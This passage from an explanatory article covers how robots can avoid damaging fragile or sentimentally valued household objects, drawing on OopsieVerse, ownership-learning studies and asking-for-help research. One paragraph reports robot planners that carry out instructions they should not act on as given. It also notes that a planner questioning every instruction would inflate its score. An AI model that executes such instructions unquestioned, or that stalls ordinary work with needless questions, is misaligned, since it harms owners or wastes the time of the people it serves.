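Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, without any further training. It opened a microwave door in 92 percent of trials, but safely in only 4 percent. It turned on a stove in 88 percent of trials, but safely in only 8 percent. The safety standard is strict, because any damage counts, including damage to the robot or the appliance. But the damage in the stove task was more than minor, since average health there was close to zero.

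The last experiment used a real robot arm, which had to shelve a cereal box next to fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. One version had learned from demonstrations by people who could not see the health values. The other had learned from a larger set, after the researchers removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. In 20 trials each, the first version behaved unsafely 75 percent of the time and the second 15 percent, while task completion was about the same (70 and 75 percent). Some of the improvement may come from better demonstrations rather than filtering, because the larger set included some by people who could see the health values. Both versions had trained on the tasks they were tested on, so the experiment doesn't show whether the caution extends to new kinds of objects.

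### Thresholds for an unfamiliar object

People set each object's thresholds by hand, so extending the cost function to a new object means estimating its thresholds. If a new ceramic vase gets the default settings, the knock listed in the table lowers its health by 2 points instead of 100. The published settings have only one entry for vases, so someone has to notice that a plastic vase needs its own. Balaji and colleagues recommend starting from a similar object and adjusting the values, and they suggest that language models could do much of this work. These adjustments require considerable judgment. In their own settings, a beer bottle has the same threshold as a wineglass (15), while a bottle of wine has 50.

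Before a robot touches an unfamiliar object, the vision-language model in *Exp-Force* (2026) uses images to predict the smallest grip force that will lift it. The researchers measured this force for 129 objects, starting each lift with a gentle grip of 0.25 newtons. A robot can measure this minimum without damaging the object, but it would have to damage the object to measure its damage threshold, which is the most force that does no harm.

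Touch and sound provide information that a camera misses. *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch* (Nakahara and Calandra, 2025) uses the noise an object makes during a grasp to judge how roughly the robot is handling it. After more than 1,500 grasps, a robot hand that combined vision with touch achieved a 17 percent higher rate of stable and gentle grasps than one with vision alone. This helps with objects the robot picks up, but not with objects it is about to hit by accident, such as a vase near its elbow.

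### What an object means to its owner

OopsieVerse does not represent ownership or sentimental value. An heirloom and a cheap item with the same settings lose the same health in the same fall. Some losses involve no damage. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, give the example of a trash-collecting robot that should discard an empty soda can but not a cherished photograph. If the robot threw the photograph away without damaging it, its health in OopsieVerse would still be 100.

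A designer could multiply each object's damage by a personal weight v_i and penalize Σ_i v_i × d_i. The fragility settings would describe how easily the cup breaks, while v_i would describe how much its owner would mind. But sensors can't measure v_i. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 people in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes perfect copies of objects. On a scale from 0 to 100, Americans valued a sweater that had belonged to President John F. Kennedy at 78.5 and its exact copy at 28.6. Indian respondents valued them at 59.9 and 49.1. Both groups valued an original moon rock well above its copy. The study concerned collectibles, not household objects, but it shows that people can value two physically identical things very differently, and that the size of the difference varies between cultures.

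Ownership is a rough guide to sentimental value and is easier to learn. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, infer who owns an object by observing who handles it over a long period, so that a robot can respond to requests such as "Find my backpack". The inference can be wrong when people borrow things. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, tested several methods in a simulated home with three family members and 34 objects, some of them shared. The table shows how often each method identified exactly the right owner or owners.

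| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model with the object's appearance and location | 18.2% |
| Language model with family roles and usage history as well | 57.4% |
| Most frequent user | 64.7% |
| The full system, which can also ask questions | 98.8% |

The full system asked an average of 28.4 questions about the 34 objects, so most of its accuracy came from the family's answers. Without the usage history gathered by watching the family for several days, it was just as accurate but needed 32.5 questions, about four more.

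Once a robot knows who owns what, it can apply general rules about property. In Tan and colleagues' system, a person tells the robot whether it may do something to a particular object. The robot looks for a rule that explains these permissions, such as "do not throw away anything that has an owner". It also stores exceptions for single objects, so it can learn that it may handle all of Blake's things except a favorite pencil. Like the two-level model, the system combines a rule for the group with a deviation for one member.

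The researchers tested the system with 20 simulated blocks, 15 of which had owners. When the robot knew the owners and had received permissions for half of the blocks, its rules were 94.5 percent accurate. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 78.7 percent, compared with 58.3 percent when assuming that everything is allowed. The robot learned prohibitions rather than numerical penalties, but the experiment tests whether feedback about some objects extends to others. The blocks were all simple colored ones, and the robot would have to learn separately which of a person's possessions matter most.

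A robot that has learned about the grandmother's cup also has to remember it at the right moment. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tested this with simulated tidying tasks. GPT-4o completed 95.0 percent of tasks when the instructions contained all the necessary information, 85.1 percent when it had to recall one earlier interaction, and 63.9 percent when it had to combine two. Agents often relied on common sense instead of what they knew about the person. The system also searched its memory using cues in the instructions, such as "my favorite mug", whereas an instruction to clear the table contains no cue about the grandmother's cup.

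### Penalize, ignore or ask

Sometimes an object fits no known kind, and the robot can't estimate its fragility or its value to the owner. For these cases, a designer has to choose whether the robot will by default treat the object as protected, ignore it or ask a person.

Suppose such an object blocks a shortcut. There is a 30 percent chance that breaking it would mean a loss of 20 for the owner, and otherwise nobody would mind. Asking takes some of the owner's time, a loss of 1. The table shows the average gain compared with taking the long way around.

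| Default | Shortcut worth 8 | Shortcut worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize (always go around) | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore (always take the shortcut) | 8 − 0.3 × 20 = 2 | 1 − 0.3 × 20 = −5 |
| Ask (take the shortcut if allowed) | 0.7 × 8 − 1 = 4.6 | 0.7 × 1 − 1 = −0.3 |

Asking is best when the shortcut is valuable; otherwise, going around is best. If the possible loss were 200 instead of 20, ignoring the object would give −52 for the first shortcut, while the other two results would stay the same. A sensible policy for side effects is therefore to avoid unfamiliar objects and ask only when avoiding them would lower the result more than asking would.

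Whitelists penalize anything not listed by default. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) reaches a similar result in a different way. Its agent treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, but only in the situations the designer had in mind. In the experiment, the training world had grass and dirt but no lava. When lava appeared in the test, many possible rewards fitted the evidence but assigned lava different values, so an agent that planned cautiously avoided it. The drawback is that such an agent has the same reason to avoid a harmless new surface.

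Better information can keep a cautious robot from giving up useful shortcuts. Such a robot could add one standard deviation to each expected cost. The fourth vase would then count as 7 + 5 = 12, and the robot would give up a shortcut worth 8. If it learns that the vase is plastic, the figure drops to about 2 + 1 = 3 and it can take the shortcut. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines this kind of caution with queries. Its agent needed about 40 queries to reach its best performance when new features appeared partway through, compared with at most 30 when all the features were there from the start.

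Ignoring an object often results from a choice made for other reasons. The distractor label that Amin and colleagues use in GIFT has this effect on a penalty, and Tan and colleagues' system lets the robot do anything that no rule forbids. The default settings in OopsieVerse come close to ignoring fragile objects. Ignoring an object does no harm until the robot breaks something valuable, so a designer may not notice the problem in testing.

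Asking works only if the robot recognizes when to ask. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested robot planners on 6,069 instructions that should not be carried out as given, such as a request for someone's favorite drink when several were on the table. The best model held back or asked for clarification in 39.0 percent of cases, and a Gemini model designed for robots did so in 16.5 percent. Better prompting raised the Gemini model's figure to 93.6 percent. But a planner that questioned every instruction would score 100 percent on this test, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model asks only when it should.

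*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) analyzes in theory how often an agent needs to ask for help when it must avoid an irreversible mistake at every step. The chances multiply, so an agent that is 99 percent safe at each of 100 steps has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding disaster overall. In the worst case, an agent that asks ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the person it asks could always have prevented one. If the person's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the share of steps on which the agent asks can fall toward zero while the agent becomes nearly as safe as the person.

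*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proposes an agent that acts alone when a situation is close to one it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. This would help with a strange object but not with the grandmother's cup, which looks so much like other cups that the robot would treat it as familiar.

The robot in *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead asks about an object when its records are incomplete. It shares its owner's view through smart glasses, checks its records on the object in the owner's hand, and asks for whatever is missing, such as whose cup it is. It can therefore ask about an object that looks ordinary. In a study with 18 people, 11 preferred this to teaching the robot on their own initiative or answering questions afterwards, although some found that the questions interrupted what they were doing. The questions covered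 ownership, use and storage, but to protect the cup, the robot would also have to ask how much the cup's owner would mind losing it.
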